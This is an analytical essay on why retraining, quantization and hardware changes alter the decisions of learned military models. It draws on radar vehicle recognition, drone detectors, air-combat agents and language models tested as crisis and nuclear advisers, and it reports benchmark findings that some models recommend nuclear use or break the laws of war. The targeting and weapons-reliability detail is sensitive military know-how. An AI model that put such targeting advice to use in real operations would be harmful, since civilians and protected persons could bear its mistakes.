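Converting a detector to run entirely on integers can lower its accuracy more for small objects than for large ones. Le and colleagues tested detectors converted this way on pictures taken from drones. The overall score of their largest model fell from 19.0 to 11.4. Its score for small objects fell by more than half, from 8.8 to 4.2, and its score for large ones fell by a quarter, from 49.5 to 37.1. Further training with simulated rounding raised the overall score to 15.0, but it carries the same risks as any other retraining.

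Rounding the parameters was probably not the main cause. An all-integer model also needs approximate versions of some mathematical functions, and Le and colleagues tested existing ones on everyday photographs. Rounding the linear layers in the main part of the network lowered the largest model's score from 50.8 to 50.6. Replacing a single function with an approximation designed for image classification lowered it to 2.1. They then designed a better approximation, which raised the score to 50.1.

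### Why close calls change

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared language models before and after compression. With six quantization methods, accuracy on seven tests stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or vice versa.

Rounding errors correct nearly as many answers as they spoil. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's most probable answer and its second most probable. Rounding shifts the probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers with a small margin, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones. On one multiple-choice test, the average margin of a model with 70 billion parameters was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One method of 4-bit rounding changed 5.0 percent of its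 right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

Suppose such a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and rounding its parameters makes 30 right answers wrong and changes 53 wrong ones. If about 40 percent of the changed wrong answers become correct, the model gains 21 right answers. Its accuracy then drops by only 0.9 points, although 83 answers have changed.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 altered copies of 19 language models and worked out how many decisions a small shift changes. A decision here is the model's choice of the next piece of text. Let ρ be the density of near-ties, meaning the share of decisions per unit of margin close to zero, and let s be the average shift in the margin. Then

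share of decisions that change ≈ ρs / 2

The rule divides by two because only a shift towards the second choice can change a decision. With ρ = 0.2 and s = 0.1, one decision in a hundred changes. The alterations included rounding, pruning and adding random noise to the weights. Different kinds of alteration changed nearly the same number of decisions when they shifted a model's probabilities by the same overall amount. The rule fails for large shifts. At 2 bits per parameter, 94 to 100 percent of decisions changed.

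Milder compression usually changes much less. In *Before the Flip* (2026), Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues rounded the parameters of a model that answers questions about pictures, such as whether there is a truck in the image. Rounding to 4 bits changed 265 of 9,000 answers, about 3 percent. It also shifted the scores for "yes" and "no" in many cases where the answer stayed the same, which would matter if a weapon acted only above a certain confidence. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one language model's probabilities stayed almost unchanged when its parameters were stored at an average of 5.59 bits each, with some parts of the model given more bits than others.

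The loss of accuracy varies between models. Michelson and colleagues found that reducing the parameters from 16 to 4 bits lowered accuracy on the drone questions by 1.25 points in one small language model, 8.2 points in another and 20 points in a third.

### The same file on different chips

Two computers can give different answers even when they run the same parameters. Michelson and colleagues ran one 4-bit model file on a desktop Mac and on the robotics board. Accuracy was 69.3 percent on the Mac and 68.3 percent on the board, but the answers differed on 224 of 1,999 questions, or 11 percent. Only the Mac was right on 79 of these, and only the board on 59. On the rest, they gave different wrong answers. When the researchers reran a sample of the 224 questions, each computer repeated its own answer every time, so the differences were not random. With a second model, the two computers' answers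 differed on only 56 questions.

Michelson and colleagues did not trace the cause, but rounding during the calculation is a likely one. Computers usually keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes earlier research in which one trained image network, run on 75 computers, produced up to 26 distinct sets of outputs.

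Integers add up to the same total in any order. As its title indicates, the same paper finds that 8-bit integers remove such differences on ARM processors, which are common in small devices. Converting a model to 8-bit integers may therefore change some of its answers once and then keep them the same on every ARM processor.

Some conversions fail outright, which even a brief test would reveal. Three of the four specialised decision models that Michelson and colleagues tried to move to the board never produced an answer there. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports that the 8-bit version of a working detector found nothing, for reasons the researchers did not determine.

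### Why networks tolerate some changes and not others

A network can lose many of its parameters and still work. *SparseGPT* (2023) describes removing at least half the weights of large language models, including one with 175 billion parameters, without retraining and with little loss of accuracy. But in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single parameter can stop a language model from producing meaningful text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on test questions fell to chance. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of this research, removing thousands of other unusually large weights from the same kind of model did little damage, though some were larger than the critical one.

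*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models for which Yu and colleagues had identified the critical parameters. In one of them, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73 to 61 percent. Removing the largest parameters from five other models had no measurable effect, so size alone does not identify a critical parameter. Those models may still have critical parameters that the researchers did not remove. Faults in very few stored bits can also ruin a network.

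Both findings can be true because importance is very unevenly distributed. Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, found a small set of highly influential parameters in language models of many types and sizes, while the vast majority had little effect. Curvature, which also determines whether two training runs drift apart, gives a way to picture this. At the end of training the error surface is nearly flat, so changing parameter i by a small amount dᵢ raises the error by about

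½hᵢdᵢ²

where hᵢ is the curvature in that parameter's direction. Suppose that a model has a million parameters with a curvature of 0.001 and one with a curvature of 10,000, and that rounding shifts each by 0.01. Ignoring interactions, the million ordinary parameters together add 0.05 to the error, and the remaining one adds 0.5. (The formula holds only for small changes, so it can't predict the effect of removing a large parameter.)

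Apple lists a single critical parameter for Llama-7B, a model with about 7 billion. A change to one randomly chosen parameter would therefore have about a 1 in 7 billion chance of hitting it, but removing a random half of the parameters would remove it half the time. Pruning succeeds partly because engineers select which parameters to remove. If they remove the smallest, an unusually large critical one survives. Engineers can also deliberately protect such parameters during compression, and Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding worked much better when they did. All this evidence comes from language models, and the image detectors that a munition is more likely to carry may not depend on single parameters in the same way.

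## What do tests of military models show?

There is much less public evidence on military models than on civilian ones, and most of it comes from testing fixed models on unfamiliar inputs. The main exception is radar, where researchers have trained hundreds of models to tell military vehicles apart. Some of their results show how much recognition can shift when only the training data change.

### The Air Force targeting experiment

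In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article on the news site Defense One, the program did well when it received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

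The 90 percent in the title is the program's confidence in its answers. Simpson gave no score for the original conditions. At that level of confidence, about 90 in 100 answers should be right, but only about 25 were. Simpson was right to find this mismatch more worrying than the low accuracy, because an operator could not have caught the errors by ignoring low-confidence answers.

Simpson blamed the training data, but the article mentions no retraining between the good result and the bad one. A fixed model failed in a new environment, which does not show how an update would affect a model. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders cannot tell which caused the drop in accuracy. The article also leaves out the type of model, the number of test images and what counted as a correct answer. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 percent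 "in real conditions", but Simpson described only a test.

ARI describes a similar failure in an operational system. Maven's image-recognition models had been trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the US military tried to use them to track refugees and found them of little use. Developers then added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. A new environment caused the failure, but the fix changed the training data, so CACE applies to the repaired models. ARI gives no accuracy figures for either version and does not compare them on the older scenes, so it is unknown whether the Ukrainian images changed what the models detected in Afghanistan.

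### Recognising vehicles by radar

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from the echoes of radio pulses sent out by a moving aircraft or satellite. It works at night and through cloud, and metal vehicles stand out in its images. Most public research on recognising targets in these images uses MSTAR, a collection of measured images of ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. In the standard test, researchers train a model on 3,671 images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees.

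Models that train on these images can reach about 95 percent accuracy. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) explains why that score makes the models look better than they are. The training and test sets show the same individual vehicles with the same equipment in the same places, so a model can do well partly by learning what the ground around each vehicle looks like. The viewing angle differs by only two degrees between the sets, whereas in the Air Force experiment it changed from oblique to nearly vertical.

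MSTAR contains three individual T-72s, which differ slightly in equipment such as side skirts. Camus and colleagues trained models on measured images that included only one of the three, then tested them on all three. They repeated the training 100 times and averaged the share of T-72 images that the models recognised:

| T-72 in the training data | Test on tank 132 | Test on tank 812 | Test on tank s7 |
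|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 132 | 93% | 65% | 65% |
| Tank 812 | 72% | 96% | 72% |
| Tank s7 | 71% | 84% | 91% |

Each row shows the same training tested on different T-72s. The models recognised the T-72 they had trained on in about 93 percent of its images and the other two T-72s in about 72 percent. This drop is another example of the new-environment problem, caused here only by switching to a different tank of the same type.

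The table also tests CACE, because the test images in each column stay the same while the training data changes. Models trained on tank 132 recognised tank 812 in 65 percent of its images, and models trained on tank s7 recognised it in 84 percent, though neither group's training data included tank 812. Each figure is an average of 100 trainings, so the random seed is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 20 points. For the BMP-2, models trained on one vehicle recognised a second vehicle in 82 percent of its images, while models trained on that second vehicle recognised it in only 77 percent.

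The same study gives some evidence of how much chance in training affects accuracy. Camus and colleagues trained 50 networks on simulated images, using the same procedure each time, and combined them in groups of ten by averaging their predictions. Across a million such groups, overall accuracy on the measured MSTAR images ranged only from 74.4 to 76.2 percent, but accuracy on one vehicle, the BTR-60 armoured personnel carrier, ranged from 54.4 to 64.1 percent. Averaging reduces the differences between networks, so single networks probably vary more. An army that retrained such a system could get almost the same overall accuracy but lose several percentage points on one type of vehicle.

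### Small changes to simulated training images

Armies rarely have enough measured images of an enemy's vehicles, so researchers simulate radar images from three-dimensional computer models. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE collection in 2019 to help them study the difference. It pairs 1,345 measured images with simulated counterparts, and researchers can train a model on simulated images and test it on measured ones. (Some also use it to study altered inputs, as in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024).)

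SAMPLE makes the task easier than it would be in war. Its makers simulated the same vehicles that the radar had measured, using notes and photographs from the measurement campaign. They also shifted each measured image to line the vehicle up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. The best training method in an earlier study reached 91 percent accuracy on these images. In 2022, Camus and colleagues undid the shifts and added images of other T-72s and BMP-2s. The best of the ten methods then reached only 49 percent. Only the test images had changed, so this drop, too, comes from a new environment.

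The researchers then moved each simulated training image a random distance of up to five pixels. One method improved from 47 to 66 percent, but another fell from 49 to 48 percent. The methods differed only in that the first trained on images altered to cause errors and the second on blends of two images. The effect of one training setting thus depended on another.

Simulated backgrounds are a particular weakness. In SAMPLE, they are generated from a uniform rough surface, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that their graininess and brightness differ visibly from those of measured backgrounds. Camus and colleagues varied the background brightness in their own simulated training images and tested the models on the same measured images. Average accuracy was 25.5 percent with a background of −20 decibels and 43.1 percent at −15 decibels, which is about three times as much reflected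 power. The brighter setting was closer to the real background, but an army might not know that in advance. When the researchers instead varied the background and several other properties at random during training, accuracy rose to 50.5 percent.

A later study isolated an even less conspicuous detail. Radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, so the ground affects how the vehicle itself looks. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, which the French defence ministry helped to fund, produced sets of 21,600 simulated images that differed only in these bounces. The models trained on them had the following accuracy on the measured MSTAR images:

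| Simulated ground in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Gently undulating | 82.3% |
| Smooth, like tarmac | 84.5% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 86.4% |

Six other rough surfaces gave between 83.4 and 85.9 percent. Most of the figures are averages of only three models, with no spread reported, so differences of a point or two between rough surfaces may be chance. The seven-point gap between flat ground and bare soil is less likely to be. All the models were tested on the same images, so the gap comes from the change in training.

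Other changes made hardly any difference. The simulator traces rays from the radar to the vehicle, and the researchers varied how much area each ray covers. Accuracy barely changed when they increased that area a hundredfold, from one square millimetre to one square centimetre. With still coarser rays it dropped, first to 81.5 percent and eventually to 42. Dry and wet ground produced only minor differences. CACE is the principle that any change might matter, and these experiments are consistent with the weak reading of it, since an engineer could hardly have predicted that the shape of the ground would matter more than its moisture.

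Training on a mixture of all nine rough surfaces removed the need to guess which one to use. Single models trained this way averaged 86.5 percent, about the same as those trained on the best single surface. On simulated test images, models trained on one surface lost an average of 3.7 points when the test surface was different, while models trained on the mixture did well on every surface. This resembles the civilian evidence that varied data can make shortcuts less useful. The measured images can't be used to test whether the same holds across real terrain, because all the MSTAR vehicles apparently stood in the same field.

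### Air-combat agents

In 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which learned agents flew simulated F-16s against each other and then against a human pilot. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one approach. Such agents learn by trial and error, which takes far more practice than a real aircraft could provide. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) adds that military flight data are often classified, and argues that a more realistic simulation of the aircraft, its sensors and its weapons lets an agent retain more of what it learned when it moves to a real aircraft.

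That move changes the environment while the model stays fixed. The main public test of it used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force modified so that software can fly it. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* reports that the X-62A flew a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. People aboard the X-62A could take control. The military called the test a success but did not disclose which aircraft won.

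So at least one agent could control a real fighter well enough for a mock dogfight. However, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, the X-62A lacks real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission other than air combat. An agent that does not have to find its enemy with a real sensor avoids the problem that made the Air Force's missile recogniser fail.

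*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports another set of X-62A flights, in September 2024, which tested software that keeps the aircraft within safety limits. The software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A human pilot was flying, so the tests measured the safety software and are not evidence on how learned agents transfer.

None of these accounts compares an agent's results in the simulator with its results in the air, or compares an agent with a retrained version of itself. Both comparisons would be useful, because in Henderson and colleagues' experiments a new random seed alone could change how well a simulated robot ran. Two agents with equal scores in the simulator might also fly a real aircraft differently, just as image networks with equal scores performed differently on unfamiliar pictures, though nobody has shown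 this for air combat.

### Language models as military advisers

Research on language models in military roles mostly asks whether one fixed model gives the same advice twice. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Each model had to recommend a course of action in its own words, 20 times per simulation. The researchers then compared every pair of answers with B, a measure of similarity in meaning that is close to 1 for identical texts:

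inconsistency = average of 1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all 190 pairs

The researchers tested the measure on altered texts to learn what its scores meant. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning, and all five models gave answers that differed by more than wording. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops, while the second recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use non-lethal force. The score can overstate the disagreement, though, since both answers began with diplomacy at the United Nations.

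This inconsistency comes from chance in how the model chooses each word, which a setting called temperature controls. It is not one of the three kinds of brittleness, because neither the model nor the input changed. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word. Shrivastava and colleagues used that setting to test 20 rewordings of the same request, a mild change to the input. The answers still differed in meaning, about as much as answers to identical requests at a temperature of 0.2.

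Newer models are inconsistent too. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, a model chose one of five actions, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on 43 percent of these questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option (a threat or actual use) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

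Chance of this sort complicates any test of an update. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of its answers to a question. Two of those answers will differ on the threat 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). An army that asked the old and new versions once each would therefore have a 32 percent chance of seeing a difference even if the update had changed nothing. To measure the update's effect, it would have to ask both versions many times and compare how often each recommends the threat.

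The benchmark shows that replacing one model with another can change the answers. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, and 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in the crisis scenarios. These models come from different developers and were trained differently in nearly every respect, so the differences are probably larger than those between two versions of one model. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to grade against, and some of the variation may be reasonable.

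The situation can matter as much as the choice of model. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three games with a deadline. This comparison changes the environment rather than the model, and it covers only six games. Still, testing the models only in open-ended crises would have given a poor idea of how they behave under a deadline.

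In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the models themselves. They tested three small models on 136 tactical scenarios from conflicts since 1945, then rounded the models' parameters to fewer bits and repeated the test. For Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with the laws of war fell from 31 percent at 16 bits to 19 percent at 8 bits and 7.5 percent at 4 bits. Its tactical quality score fell less steeply, from 0.17 to 0.10, so a test of tactics alone would have understated the damage. The other two models showed the same pattern. The researchers did not retrain the models, but rounding changed the parameters after the first test, and CACE is a warning about this situation.

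There are reasons to be cautious about these results. All three models broke the law in most cases even before rounding, so no army should have considered them. Other language models graded them, although they followed checklists from military lawyers. The drop at 8 bits is also surprisingly large, since 8-bit rounding usually changes little.

### Updates and accidents

None of these studies retrains a military model and reports which of its individual decisions changed, though the experiment would take little work. In 2022, Camus and colleagues already had 50 networks and a public test set, and needed only to count the images on which the networks disagreed, but they published accuracies instead.

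Outside researchers cannot run the experiment on the models that matter most, those fine-tuned for military use, because they have no access to them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests commercial language models in a simulated crisis, warns that its results do not predict how those military models would behave. Armed forces may have run the experiment in secret.

Systems that keep a memory are harder still to compare. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent that stores what it has seen is a different system from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. Its memory is part of its input, so it can change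 even when its parameters don't. If its decisions shifted after an update, an army could be unable to tell whether the new parameters or the accumulated memory caused the shift.

None of these sources describes an accident that investigators traced to a model update, which would be more direct evidence of danger. Present reporting does not trace the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, to such an update. The US military was using the Maven system to help choose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes failures in ageing target databases, and its headline refers to a missed note that one of the targets was a school. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that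 its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. If the records were out of date, a rule-based program that relied on them could have made the same mistake.

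## Does this sensitivity make learned weapons unreliable in changing environments?

Without a known accident caused by a model update, the case against learned weapons rests on an argument. In full it has six steps:

1. War changes the conditions in which a weapon works.
2. A model that stays the same then makes more mistakes.
3. The army therefore has to retrain it.
4. Retraining can change the model's decisions anywhere, including on cases unrelated to the reason for the update.
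5. Tests of the old version therefore no longer vouch for the new one.
6. War leaves too little time to test again.

If all six steps hold, an army cannot have a model that is both up to date and tested. Each of the critics discussed here supplies some of the steps. Most focus on the first two, which describe distribution shift, and only step 4 describes CACE.

### Why a fixed model gets worse

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues for steps 1 and 2. An autonomous weapon needs complete, relevant and accurate data that resemble the data used to develop and test it, and such data are hard to collect in battle. The weapon will therefore fail in ways that no one can anticipate. He calls these failures "known unknowns" because an army can know that they will happen without knowing what they will be.

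Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 demonstration of a targeting algorithm by an executive of a military sensor company. The algorithm could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but it marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets.

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, define degradation as what happens when the world changes and nobody retrains the model. For example, an army that changes its uniforms may make its soldiers harder for the model to recognise. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, imagine a site that resembles places where enemies operated in earlier wars, but which civilians began using for supplies after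 the training data were collected. The model correctly recognises the old pattern and gives the site high priority as a target. Both cases are hypothetical, but Maven did start poorly in Ukraine, and steps 1 and 2 are not seriously disputed.

A military can try to avoid the problem by using the weapon only where conditions stay the same. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) concludes that a weapon which performs every step of a mission autonomously is in all likelihood not feasible, militarily desirable or legal, but that limited autonomy, for specific tasks under specific conditions, could be feasible and lawful. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects approaching over open sea will encounter few unfamiliar conditions, and the crew can switch it off near a busy airport. Step 2 then does little harm, because the conditions that would cause the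 model to make errors lie outside the area in which the crew may use the gun.

This reply works for limits that somebody can enforce. A navigation system can keep a drone inside a box on the map, but it can't keep civilians out of the box or stop the enemy from driving civilian trucks. Holland Michel told Popular Science that even a weapon meant to attack only other machines could hit people if it had incomplete data about a building. The model may also give no warning, because it produces an answer even for inputs far from anything in its training data, as Stadelmann and colleagues point out.

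### Freeze or update

When a weapon's model no longer fits the battlefield, an army can withdraw the weapon, and sometimes it should. If it needs the weapon, it can keep using the old model even though its mistakes become more frequent, or it can install a new one without yet knowing what mistakes that model makes.

At least it can usually choose when to take the second risk because, as Stadelmann and colleagues note, nearly all deployed learned systems have fixed parameters and do not keep learning in use. But Walker's 2019 thesis describes autonomous weapons as a "self-learning" category, and some of Colijn and Podar's scenarios involve weapons that adapt during a conflict. Such a weapon would go through steps 3 to 5 without anyone deciding to update it.

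A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a frozen model's error rate rises by d percentage points a month, the army trains a new version every R months, and testing takes T months. Each version is T months old when it enters service and T + R months old when the next one replaces it. On average, its age therefore adds this much to the error rate:

d(T + R/2)

With d = 1, R = 6 and T = 3, the average is 6 points. Without testing it would be 3 points, so the delay for testing costs dT, or 3 points. Now suppose that a share b of new versions have a hidden fault that adds h points to the error rate, and that testing would catch every such fault. Skipping the tests then costs bh points on average, so testing is worthwhile if

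bh > dT

If one version in ten is faulty, three months of testing pays only if a fault adds more than 30 points. If testing takes a week, a fault of about 2.5 points is enough to justify it. (This leaves out the extra delay when a version fails its test, and it counts all errors as equally bad, which they are not.)

The dilemma is therefore severe when conditions change fast and testing is slow, but quick testing makes it mild. None of the public evidence on military models gives b or h for a fielded weapon, so nobody outside the armed forces can say how severe the dilemma is in practice.

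Some writers treat retraining simply as the cure. According to the Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit*, operators can in principle check a machine's identification of an object and, if it is wrong, retrain the model to make it more reliable. This is a reasonable way to address the mistake they found, but it leaves open how retraining affects identifications that were already right.

Updating a model for one front can also make it perform worse elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler et al.) warns that repeated tuning for a narrow setting can fit a model too closely to it. A weapon trained on many climates but tuned and checked only in temperate Europe might then do badly in the tropics, although its original training covered them. An army that had frozen the model would have kept that ability. Most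 of the paper is about unfamiliar environments and gradual drift, but this passage comes close to CACE because it describes a change in training that damages performance somewhere else.

Stadelmann and colleagues propose a remedy that would make updates routine. Soldiers and AI assistants would train together in special centres, and recordings of the exercises would later be used to fine-tune each assistant to its team. This could make the soldiers better at noticing the assistant's mistakes. But an army with 1,000 such teams would have 1,000 different models, each of which might change after every exercise. Stadelmann and colleagues call the idea speculative and list the loss of earlier learning among the problems researchers would have to solve first.

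### What retraining puts in doubt

Few critics of autonomous weapons argue for step 4 directly. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP 2022) does so in passing, listing catastrophic forgetting, in which learning from new data erases older abilities, among the known weaknesses of AI systems. Walker comes close in his thesis, which describes tightly coupled routines. According to Hamilton and Wood, his argument in his 2025 book relies more on the environment. He argues there that no single set of rules can prepare an autonomous weapon for the uncertainty of war, and that a machine able to grasp the meaning of its surroundings is not feasible.

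Stadelmann and colleagues say that accuracy in testing is a poor guide to performance in deployment, partly because of underspecification and distribution shift. Underspecification is part of the mechanism behind CACE, but they apply it to a model already in use, not to an update. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) cover both problems more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*. They argue that designing, building and deploying an AI system involves so many stages that nobody can account for every source of error.

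The best support for step 4 therefore comes from software engineers and from experiments on civilian models, in which changing only the random seed could change a tenth of the answers. This evidence establishes the modest claim that any given decision could change after an update.

Defenders of learned weapons can accept this and still deny that it matters. Jordan found that retraining a network on the same data hardly changes its accuracy on familiar pictures, so a commander who cares only how many mistakes to expect, not which ones, can treat the retrained versions as interchangeable.

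But this reply is strongest when nothing has changed. Jordan's networks differed more on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and the critics' argument starts with a battlefield that has become unfamiliar. Updating a model for a new battlefield also adds new data, which can push many decisions in the same direction. Even if average performance stays the same, the mistakes can shift to people the law protects.

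Old tests can still provide some evidence about a new version, so step 5 is too strong if it means that they become worthless. Armies already rely on untested ammunition because they have fired other rounds from the same batch. Similarly, an army could use one procedure to train 20 versions of a model, test them all and draw conclusions about a twenty-first. If all 20 passed, it could be 95 percent confident that the procedure produces a failing version no more than about 14 percent of the time. That is not much evidence for a weapon. It also applies only while the procedure and the kind of data stay the same, but an update for a new front usually changes the data.

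Armies may lose less here than step 5 implies, since their original tests may be weak too. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the US Defense Department lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, and that this endangers military effectiveness and compliance with the law of war.

### Predictability and protected people

Many participants in the debate agree that weapons should be predictable, but they define predictability differently. Taddeo and colleagues call a system predictable to the extent that people can foresee its behaviour. By this definition, even a correct result is unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen it when the system went into use. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) treats predictability together with understandability, and says a military system should do what people expect, for reasons they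 can follow. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is about anticipating indicators such as performance and safety, and argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance.

Engineers may know that a retrained model will be right about 95 percent of the time without knowing which objects it will get wrong. Even if that average stays steady, a weapon that makes many decisions will make frequent mistakes. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection system that is right 95 percent of the time on each picture but needs 30 pictures to check one item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. A drone that classified 30 objects in one flight with the same accuracy would have the same chance of making at least one mistake.

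Hamilton and Wood report a view common among military practitioners that the weapon carries out the commander's decision to use it and makes no decisions itself. It does so within a range of behaviour that the people who developed, trained and deployed it have accepted. On this view, an army needs to know only that range, not what the weapon will do each time. This is a good answer to critics who demand certainty about every shot, but it makes updates more important, because people who accepted the old version's range have not accepted the new one's.

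The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and to spare the wounded, those who surrender, and medical staff and vehicles. A commander therefore needs to know how often the weapon makes mistakes about each kind of person and object likely to be in the area. Predicting these error rates is more useful for following the law than predicting single decisions or the average error rate over a test set, which can be low even if the weapon often makes mistakes about one of these kinds.

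Suppose an army tests two versions of a model on 10,000 civilian vehicles and counts how many each version wrongly marks as military:

| Type of vehicle | Number tested | Old version's mistakes | New version's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 8,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Trucks | 1,900 | 39 | 20 |
| Ambulances | 100 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

Both versions misclassify 1 percent of the vehicles. The new version is better on cars and trucks, which make up 99 percent of the test, but it marks 40 percent of the ambulances as military, up from 1 percent. Low churn would not rule out this problem, since as few as 78 changed answers, or 0.78 percent of the total, could produce it. The army would notice only if somebody had labelled the ambulances as a separate group and checked that group's error rate.

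A commander could not lawfully send the new version to an area where ambulances were operating. The unchanged error rate is no defence, because correctly sparing a car does not legally offset an attack on an ambulance. The new version might be the better choice over the open sea, where there are no ambulances.

Such changes also create a problem for accountability. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox in which it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated, yet everybody knows that autonomous systems fail, which may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. For example, an officer who approves an untested update could not have known about the ambulances, but did know that retraining can move mistakes around.

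Taddeo and colleagues suggest borrowing a principle from safety regulation, under which risk must be as low as reasonably practical and graver decisions call for lower risk. This principle fits the problem of updates well, though its effect would depend greatly on what counts as practical in a war.

### Is there really too little time to test?

Step 6 has the least support. Holland Michel told Popular Science that soldiers in a fast-moving situation might not have time to audit a system's assessment. He was talking about one output during an operation, such as a drone's report that an area holds few civilians. Testing a new version before anyone uses it is a separate task, done on a different timetable.

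Some of that testing is quick, because a computer can run both versions on stored pictures and list the answers that changed. Collecting and labelling pictures of the new conditions is slower, and field trials presumably take longer still. An army at war may therefore be able to check quickly whether an update has damaged old abilities, but not whether the new version works on the changed battlefield. CACE mainly concerns the old abilities, so a shortage of time hinders testing for it less than testing for distribution shift.

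Haste can also be a policy choice. ARI quotes the US Secretary of War's call to adopt AI at "wartime speed". If leaders skip tests to move faster, that does not show the tests were impossible.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Older weapons, whose behaviour engineers could specify in advance, are less reliable than they appear in critics' frequent comparisons with learned weapons. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which ran on written rules rather than a learned model, shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

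In the first case, according to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and that its criteria for such missiles were too broad.

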